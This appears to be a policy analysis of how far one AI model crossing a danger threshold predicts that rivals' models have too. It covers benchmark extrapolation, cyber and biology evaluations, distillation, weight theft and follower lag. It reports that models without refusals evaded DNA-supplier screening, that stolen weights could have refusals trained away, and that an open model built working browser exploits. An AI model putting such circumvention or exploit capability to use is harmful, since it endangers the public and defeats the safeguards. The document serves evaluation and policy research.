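The data Ruan and colleagues published are enough to try predicting a score for a developer not in the fitting data. We can try to predict how Yi 34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. 01.AI trained the model with about 6.1 × 10^23 operations, and it scored 76.4%.

| Model | Training compute (10^23 operations) | MMLU score |
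|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 5.5 | 63.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 | 66.5% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 7.7 | 74.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 | 69.8% |
| Yi 6B | 1.1 | 64.1% |

Suppose first that nobody has tested any Yi model. The best available estimate is then the average score of the four models from other developers with similar compute. Corrected for lucky guesses and converted to log-odds, as in Mertens and colleagues' study, those four scores average 0.33, which corresponds to a score of 69%. The true score is 7.6 points higher than this estimate and exceeds all four models' scores.

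The prediction improves when it also uses Yi 6B, whose log-odds after the same correction are 0.09. In four other families (Llama, Llama 2, Qwen and Qwen1.5), log-odds rose from a smaller to a larger model by an average of 1.12 for each tenfold increase in compute. Yi 34B had 5.7 times the compute of Yi 6B, or about three quarters of a power of ten, so its log-odds should be higher by 0.85. The total is 0.93, which corresponds to a score of 79%. The error is now about 2.5 points, smaller than before and in the opposite direction.

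Yi 6B helps because it shows that 01.AI was unusually efficient. It scored slightly higher than Llama 65B with a fifth of the compute, which an outsider could not have guessed from compute alone. The calculation leaves out CodeLlama 34B, which Meta trained further on code. Including that family would worsen both forecasts, to 66% and 83%, but the small model would still reduce the error.

Using a score from the developer's own smaller model doesn't always improve the prediction. Llama 2 70B scored 69.8%. When Meta is the missing developer, predicting that score from the two remaining models of similar compute, Yi 34B and Qwen1.5 32B, gives 75%, about 5.5 points too high. Starting from Llama 2 7B and using the slopes of the Yi and Qwen families gives 60%, about ten points too low. Llama 2 improved faster with compute than those families did, and the tenfold jump from the small model to the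 large one magnified the error from assuming a shared slope. Cai and colleagues suggest letting slopes vary between families as a next step. That would require at least two tested models from a new family, and preferably more.

### Where prediction fails

A small model is least informative when it can barely do the task. Falcon 7B scored 27.8% on MMLU, where blind guessing gives 25%. The procedure that worked for Yi would predict about 30% for Falcon 40B, which scored 57%. Ruan and colleagues showed that many such jumps look smooth once enough models are included, and that models only slightly above chance can be used to predict where scores will rise. But their margins of error were wider when few of the fitted models scored above chance. When the first model crosses a danger threshold, the earlier models may all have scored near zero on the test. That would leave little basis for estimating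 how much less compute, or how much less efficiency, would still be enough to cross it.

Tests that models have nearly mastered do little to separate the best models. The five best coding models in Amin's data were within 1.3 points on SWE-bench, while their science scores ranged over 9.1 points. A forecaster who ranked those five by coding score would be relying mostly on noise. At 100%, the log-odds are infinite, and the score shows only that the model is better than the test can measure. When Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's exploit benchmark, for example, that result alone could not show whether a slightly weaker rival would also have reached the Critical level.

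New training methods also make the forecasts wrong, because they change the efficiency that was estimated from the small model. Microsoft's Phi-2, trained partly on synthetic text, scored 58% on MMLU with 2.3 × 10^22 operations. Two models from other developers with almost the same compute, Pythia 12B and XGLM 7.5B, scored 26% and 28%, so a forecast based on them would have been far too low. Ruan and colleagues point out that the total for the Phi models leaves out the compute used to generate their training data, which explains some of the advantage.

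The arrival of reasoning models had a similar effect. GPT-4o and o1 are 7.8 points apart on coding in Amin's data, so his line would put them four points apart on science, but the actual gap was 24 points. A regulator who had tested GPT-4o and assumed o1 belonged to the same family would have badly underestimated o1. A small model is a reasonable stand-in for a large one only if the developer built both the same way, including post-training, and outsiders usually have to trust the developer's claim that it did.

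Danger tests often have few tasks. OpenAI's second exploit test for Astra, for example, used 20 software flaws. With so few tasks, even a perfect forecast of a model's ability could miss its score. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each of 20 independent tasks, the standard error of its score is 11 points, which is larger than the average error in Amin's study. With 500 tasks, the standard error would be about two points.

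The public benchmarks are also more uniform than danger tests. Ruan and colleagues took most of their scores from leaderboards that run every model the same way. Companies often design their own danger tests and put different amounts of effort into eliciting a model's abilities, so a model's score partly reflects who tested it. Forecasting methods need results from many models on the same test, and no such set of results is public for most dangerous abilities.

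## Are developers' models equally dangerous in biology, cyber and AI research?

Two models of equal general ability can differ a lot in one dangerous skill. The best public comparisons come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and a few independent testers, who test several companies' models under the same rules. Their results suggest that leading models are fairly close in biological knowledge and further apart in cybersecurity, especially in writing working exploits. There are few comparable results for AI research. When a model crosses the threshold for one hazard, a regulator assessing other developers' models needs to know how much of the hazardous skill comes with general ability and how much a developer adds on purpose.

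### How much one general factor explains

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first such sum captures about half of the variation in the data behind the public capability index. Its weights are all positive, as one would expect of a general ability. A second component, barely distinguishable from noise, gives positive weight to office and computer-use tasks and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all OpenAI's.

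The share of variation that one factor explains depends on which tests go into the analysis. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models, but the analysis uses ten popular benchmarks that overlap heavily. One earlier study found one factor and another found three. The *ADELE technical blog* links this conflict to sets of tests too narrow for this kind of analysis.

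Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 inside a category such as coding and 0.68 across categories. If general ability has a correlation of 0.73 with some hazardous skill, it accounts for 0.73², or 53%, of the variation in that skill, and the standard deviation of what remains is √(1 − 0.73²) = 0.68 of the original. Two models with identical general ability would then typically differ in the skill by 0.68 × √2 = 0.97 standard deviations, compared with 1.41 for two models picked at random. So learning that a rival's model is equally capable overall removes about a third of the uncertainty about how the two compare on that skill. If the correlation were 0.90, the median between the index and the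 benchmarks that feed into it, it would remove a little over half.

Even the correlation of 0.73 may be too high for a regulator's purposes. Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart inflates the correlations, because the newer models score higher on almost any test. A regulator compares models released within months of each other, where this effect is mostly absent.

Developers also have recognisable strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds this pattern in most generations of Claude, although the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Amin found a correlation of 0.72 between coding and science scores, but Anthropic's models averaged 6.9 points below the science score predicted from their coding, and Google's averaged 5.5 points above. These profiles can change quickly, so a company's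 past profile is an unreliable guide to its next model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below its predicted science score, while Opus 4.6 was about 3.4 points above.

None of these numbers comes from hazard tests. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a cyber version. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own field. A low score on the index therefore doesn't show that a model trained mainly for hacking is safe.

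### Cybersecurity

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) compares an open-weight Chinese model released three weeks earlier with four others. CAISI used common agent software and fixed budgets. It turned off the Anthropic and OpenAI models' outer filters but left in place the refusals they had learned in training. In the capture-the-flag test, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far it gets towards running code of its own choosing.

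| Model | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Software porting (PortBench) | Capture the flag | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 80.1% | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 60.7% | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 41.7% | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4% | 43.8% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | no result |

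The five models have similar scores in the science column, but Mythos Preview scored almost three times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Much of that contrast arises because all five are close to the maximum score on the science test, which leaves little room for differences to show. PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, still leaves the models room to improve, and its scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the capture-the-flag scores. Five models are very few, but it looks as though a good general software test would have revealed most of the cyber differences here.

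The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 varied by benchmark. Mythos Preview was two points ahead on PortBench, five behind on capture the flag, and more than 16 ahead on ExploitBench. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI could not show a similar lead in finding flaws. Earlier models were already good at that, and in curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Several companies' models would probably have crossed a threshold for finding flaws that spring, but perhaps only Anthropic's would have crossed one for exploiting them.

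The result also depended on which version of the model the testers had. UK AISI tests models on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later also succeeded in 3 of 10. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) then reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 and completed a second network that no model had completed before. With ten attempts each, two equally skilled models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the first network alone doesn't establish that Anthropic was ahead.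 The second network and the exploit tests are stronger evidence that it was.

Chinese models are better evidence of how close developers outside the leading American companies are when one model crosses a cyber danger threshold. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. Inferring its cyber ability from its overall ability would therefore have underestimated it by only about two months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only with Opus 4.5 on the simulated network, which puts it four to seven months behind the frontier.

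DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a prediction of cyber ability depends on the measure of general ability used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was level with models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), whose tests included unpublished ones, put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's overall scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749, and both got 32% on capture the flag. The overall and cyber results agree partly because cyber makes up a fifth of the overall score. Still, a regulator relying on DeepSeek's benchmarks would have expected a capture-the-flag score closer to Opus 4.6's 46%.

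In late July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32% on ExploitBench, mostly for intermediate steps. K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. It did take over the whole "The Last Ones" network in one of ten attempts. K3 would therefore have met a trigger worded as "can take over a small undefended network" but not one worded as "can write exploits that run arbitrary code".

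Google's and Meta's cyber capabilities are harder to estimate. On CyScenarioBench, an end-to-end attack test from the security company Irregular, Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Opus 4.8, and zero for both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Irregular confirmed that the figures are comparable across companies. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, so its age explains part of the gap. The test also counts only complete runs, so a model that got most of the way through every attack would score zero.

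### Biology

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped create the test, reports scores of 37.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.6% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

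The three models scored within ten points of each other, even though o3 led that Claude model (listed as Claude 3.6 Sonnet) by 16 points, or about a year of progress, in the scores Kaplan published from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three outperformed most of the experts. SecureBio notes that Gemini 1.5 Pro had beaten the median virologist in February 2024, before reasoning models existed. This kind of troubleshooting skill therefore seems to come mainly from pretraining, which companies do on much the same public text, and less from later training, where they differ most.

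Newer results point the same way. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median human expert on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got perfect scores for programming a laboratory robot, although they are 20 points apart on graduate science in Amin's data. The robot task is largely coding, and the two models are about equally good at that. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and cyber, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

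Refusals make raw biology scores misleading. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 each refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its tests. A model that would answer 60% of the questions correctly but refuses half of them at random scores 30%, so it can look weaker than a less capable model that answers everything.

One task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much refusals can change a test result. The task measures whether a model can get around the screening that DNA suppliers use. A variant of GPT-5.6 Sol without learned refusals set a new record, although its method would be inconvenient in practice. The version meant for launch refused the task. The two versions have much the same underlying ability, and someone who stole the parameters could train the refusals away.

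These tests measure knowledge, planning and laboratory programming. The companies' biology thresholds concern whether a novice would succeed at hands-on lab work, which these tests don't measure.

### AI research

Public evidence is thinnest for AI research. UK AISI's autonomy tests include simplified AI research tasks, but its graph of the results shows only the best score so far at each date, so it can't be used to compare companies.

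Software engineering benchmarks are the nearest substitute for a direct test of AI research ability. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61%. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 led by a smaller margin, 87% to 81%. Neither benchmark measures the ability to choose experiments or interpret ambiguous results, which research also requires.

The danger depends less on the model alone in AI research than in biology. The answer to a virologist's question is the same whichever company's model gives it, but how much a model speeds up AI research also depends on the developer's chips, code, internal tools and staff. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before reflects the combined effect of the model and these resources.

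### Where the gaps come from

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce the same benchmark correlations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer can only raise or lower performance on all tasks together. In the "contingent" world, a developer has to work on each skill separately, and scores rise together because customers want all the skills. Epoch AI treats Claude's uneven profile and companies' spending on specialised data and reinforcement learning environments as slight evidence for the contingent world.

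Whether we are in the deep world or the contingent world matters a great deal for a halt. In the deep world, a rival's model of equal general ability has the hazardous skill whether or not the rival wanted it to. In the contingent world, the model has the skill only if the rival trained it for something similar. Companies do train models to code, which is close to exploit writing, because customers pay for it. Heavy investment in practice environments for code is therefore one possible reason for Anthropic's lead in exploits, and the size of the Mythos models is another.

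Biological knowledge comes more from text, which a developer can remove from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models of the same design from scratch, filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered ones on tests of hazardous biology, but just as well on unrelated tests. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

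That is the clearest counterexample to inferring danger from compute or general ability, because the models matched on both but differed in how hazardous they were. The models were small, though, and a frontier model might infer some of the information filtered out of its training data. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering was also effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable once someone fine-tuned them. A filtered model may be more dangerous than its test scores suggest if it has internet access or its owner can retrain it.

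### Why the companies' threshold reports don't line up

Companies define their danger thresholds differently. The definitions are most similar in biology, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's both concern help to people with little training. For AI research, OpenAI's 2025 framework rated a model High if it helped as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's 2025 policy set the threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model could easily meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so OpenAI could declare a crossing while Anthropic, with an identical model, correctly declared none.

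Test scores with similar names can also measure different things. According to Epoch AI's notes on its cyber index, OpenAI counts a capture-the-flag challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and a network attack if any of 16 does. Anthropic allows eight attempts on its test of flaws in financial contracts, and UK AISI reports the average success rate of single attempts. A model that succeeds 15% of the time on every task would score 15% under UK AISI's rule, 73% with eight attempts, 86% with 12 and 93% with 16.

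Scores also depend on elicitation. CAISI found that Z.ai's recommended prompt raised mathematics test scores by 5% to 10%. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its long-running comparisons, and acknowledges that this understates their abilities. Recent models gain most from a higher limit, so the cap probably narrows the measured gap between a new model and an older rival. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21% in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

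Running models through the same testing pipeline removes many of these problems. SecureBio now publishes biology scores for models from nine companies, using identical configurations. However, such a pipeline can only include models that testers can access, so it leaves out untested runs.

### Where a crossing carries over best

One model crossing a danger threshold is the best evidence of what other companies' models can do when the threshold measures biological knowledge. Several companies' models outscored experts early, even though the models differed considerably in general ability. The main exception is a developer that filtered its training data, and such a developer can document the filtering. The inference is weaker if the first model crossed the threshold in a trial where novices did real laboratory work, because success then also depends on how patiently and clearly the model guides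 them.

When one model crosses a danger threshold in cyber, that is weaker evidence that rivals' models have crossed it too, especially for the hardest skills. Progress at a single company can be abrupt. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival level with Sol, itself a frontier model that summer, would have been far short of Astra. When a first model crosses the threshold by writing advanced exploits, the leading rivals need testing straight away, but there is a fair chance that they will fall short.

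A model crossing the danger threshold in AI research is weaker evidence about other developers than a crossing in biology or cyber. A rival with an identical model but a tenth of the chips could run far fewer experiments, so its research would speed up less.

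## How fast does the know-how spread once one developer has shown a capability?

The best open-weight and Chinese models have recently trailed the frontier by about four to seven months. Followers close that gap partly through their own work and partly with the leader's help, which is often unwilling. When one model crosses a danger threshold, that is therefore evidence about other companies' runs, and it can also help those companies catch up. If a rival finished its model before the leader had shown the capability, that model can only be dangerous because the two companies work in similar ways. A rival that is still training can react to the news, for example by adding practice environments for the skill, and a run that would have fallen short may then cross the threshold.

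### Learning that it can be done

When one developer announces a capability, others learn at least that it is achievable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four-minute mile" effect, in which other developers put effort into a breakthrough once someone has shown that it is possible. They no longer risk spending a year on something that can't be done, but they still have to find a method and supply the compute, data and staff. Even so, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

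Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It did not explain how it had trained the model, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, just over four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

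DeepSeek probably took longer than four months to develop the whole method behind R1. It had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it already had part of the method when OpenAI showed how much the approach could achieve. The lag also depends on what counts as a match. On the public capability index, Epoch AI scores the updated R1 of May 2025 at 142.2, about level with the full o1, released in December 2024. By that measure, DeepSeek may have needed closer to five months to match the full model.

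### Published methods and people who move

Other developers can learn the method as well as the goal from a published paper. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, examines how this worked for GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, and covers nine similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. It took 23 months for anyone to explicitly replicate GPT-3 and openly release an equally good model, which Meta did with OPT-175B in May 2022.

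DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so for a year an outsider relying on public information would have wrongly concluded that DeepMind had not yet caught up.

In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) found that the main obstacle for followers was getting enough compute. At first, groups built their own GPT-3-like models by making small changes to existing methods, and none released the result. After the release of OPT-175B, open publication became the main way such models spread, since groups could download one instead of training it. The field has far more money and experienced engineers than it did in 2020, but followers still lack compute more than anything else.

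Companies have become more secretive, which makes the people who know the unpublished methods more valuable. A researcher who changes jobs can bring a sense of which ideas failed, which may save the new employer months of experiments. The new employer still needs the hardware to train the model and usually has to rebuild the code. Several people who had worked on GPT-3 founded Anthropic in 2021.

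Researchers move both ways between leading developers and followers. Epoch AI notes that some have gone from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, but that the best-funded companies also hire from everyone else. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves probably help the leading American companies keep up with one another more than they help Chinese followers catch up.

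Employees sometimes take confidential material as well as what they remember. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

### Training on the leader's answers

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The follower gets worked examples of the skill without learning how the leader produced it. It still needs its own reasonably strong pretrained model.

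DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models by training them on R1's output. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. With 1.5 billion parameters, the scores fell to 83.9% and 33.8%. Distillation into a small model seems to preserve a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge. If that holds for dangerous skills, distillation should help a follower more with writing exploits than with biology, although followers already get much of their biological knowledge from public text.

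Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs to reach broadly similar capability by several times, but less than tenfold. It also doubts that imitation alone can produce reasoning that works across many settings, because that usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

The argument over how much Chinese companies' models depend on distillation began in earnest in February 2026, when OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee. According to written testimony by Mahmood, the memo accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation. Just Security reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and hiding their access behind third-party routers.

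Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies mostly sought Claude's reasoning, tool use and coding capabilities. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

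Those figures suggest that distillation from Claude mattered much more to some companies than to others. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, DeepSeek's exchanges would total about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI says are enough to distil R1. So the Claude traffic could have greatly improved MiniMax's post-training, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek's success well unless DeepSeek took much more from other companies.

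In September the US government backed the accusation. A joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had accused, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies put the amount taken since 2024 at billions of tokens. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026). Analysts offered another explanation, that scarce chips had pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient ways of running the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others.

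People close to the matter also disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. In a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official says Washington believes it is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also found that Chinese universities and companies openly describe the practice in papers. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers to help train a Qwen model. Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts in July as a standard technique, and Anthropic itself calls it widely used and legitimate when companies apply it to their own models.

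Anthropic has a stake in the answer. It cited distillation when it argued for tighter export controls in July, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Chip controls look less effective if Chinese companies catch up mainly through their own ingenuity.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. Only one anonymous source is cited as blaming this partly on better safeguards against distillation, and in the same week Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size. Distillation seems to help followers catch up, perhaps by a few months, but it doesn't seem to be the whole reason Chinese models are close.

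The training compute of a distilled model, such as Nvidia's Minitron, doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. The US agencies claim that distillation allowed DeepSeek to understate its training costs.

### Stolen and published weights

A thief who copies a model's weights (its parameters) gets the whole capability at once. The thief then needs only enough hardware to run the model and perhaps some fine-tuning to remove its refusals. Observers have no lag to estimate, and they can't infer what the thief can do from the thief's own training runs. Theft can also happen soon after a release. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model were circulating online about a week after Meta offered them to approved researchers.

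Publishing a model's weights makes its capabilities available to everyone. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### How far behind the followers are

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so estimates of how far open-weight and Chinese models lag largely describe the same companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of the gap. DeepSeek, quoted by Lawfare, estimates that its V4 model trails the frontier by three to six months, but the US government's testers put the gap at about eight months.

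| Source | What it compares | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, cyber | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 in 2025) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
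| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Just Security | Chinese models | Average since 2023 | About 7 months |

The two figures for early 2026, four months and six, use different definitions of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. It re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as level with the frontier if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, which gives a lag of four months. The lag is six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the frontier's. So after roughly four months an outsider can no longer rule out that a follower has caught up, and after six it probably has. A precautionary rule would use the shorter figure.

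Epoch AI warns that both may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the index leaves out models that the leading companies have not released. The average gap in scores was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3% in test scores, the smallest on record. That figure can't be converted into a lag in months.

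Lags in months can mislead too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Suppose a follower is eight points behind, and the leader gained its last eight points at 28 points a year. The leader was at the follower's level about three and a half months ago. If the follower is gaining 14 points a year, it will need about seven months to reach the leader's current level. Most published estimates give the first figure, but the timing of a halt depends on the second. When the leader has recently sped up, as Anthropic has, the published figure is likely to be too short.

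### What slows the spread

Limited compute slows followers the most. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In Epoch AI's illustration, even a follower that learned the leader's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would keep improving during that time. In practice, followers also have to find out what works. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying spares them only part of the research.

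Export limits work mainly by making compute scarcer. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek delayed V4 significantly because it tried and failed to train the model on Huawei chips before going back to Nvidia's. It could go back because it still had access to older chips and the restrictions had gaps. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

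Secrecy about methods slows followers less than it once did, because they can learn from a released model's behaviour. If the developer withholds the model, outsiders cannot collect its answers, but rivals can still learn from an announcement that the capability exists and roughly what to aim for. They can also still gain know-how through staff moves or theft. Withholding a model should therefore slow followers that depend on distillation but make little difference to a leading rival with its own compute and research. OpenAI had a model roughly equal to Claude Mythos Preview within eleven weeks, even though Anthropic had given access only to selected partners.

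The Mythos case doesn't show how much longer other developers needed. GLM-5.3 was announced on 14 August, four months after Mythos Preview, and Axios described it as nearly as good at hacking as American models. If it trails the frontier by Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months, it matches the best models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview. In that case, the best open model had not matched Mythos Preview after four months, but that would be expected from the ordinary lag alone. Anthropic had also released Fable 5, from the same class of models, to the public in June, so the period without public access was short.

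### How long a halt or a "not yet" stays useful

If only the leader stops, stopping gains roughly as much time as its nearest capable follower needs to reach the same point. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models, before similar capabilities spread without the same safeguards. On recent figures, that gap is four to seven months. The gap between the leader and another leading American company may be a few weeks or nothing, judging by the intervals between declared crossings.

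However, the lag may change once the leader stops. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, including smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. The follower that is eight points behind and gains 14 points a year would catch up in seven months. If half of that pace came from the leader and the leader cut off that help, catching up would take 14 months. The half is an invented figure, and the dispute over distillation shows how little agreement there is on the true share. A leader that halted training but kept selling its best model would gain less time, since followers could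 keep learning from it.

A judgement that a follower has not yet reached the threshold goes out of date about as fast as the know-how spreads. If lags were spread evenly between four and seven months, a "not yet" issued on the day of the leader's release would be correct for four months and have a 50% chance of being wrong by five and a half. In fact it would become wrong sooner, because published lags are measured from release to release, and a follower's model exists before it is released.

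The GLM models show how quickly another developer can gain a capability. On 8 July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 five weeks later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". By the end of October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A regulator watching for new pretraining runs would have seen none between the two models. A judgment that a developer does not yet have a capability should therefore expire after a few months at most, or immediately if the developer does substantial further post-training.

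## How far should one crossing raise the probability that an untested run is dangerous?

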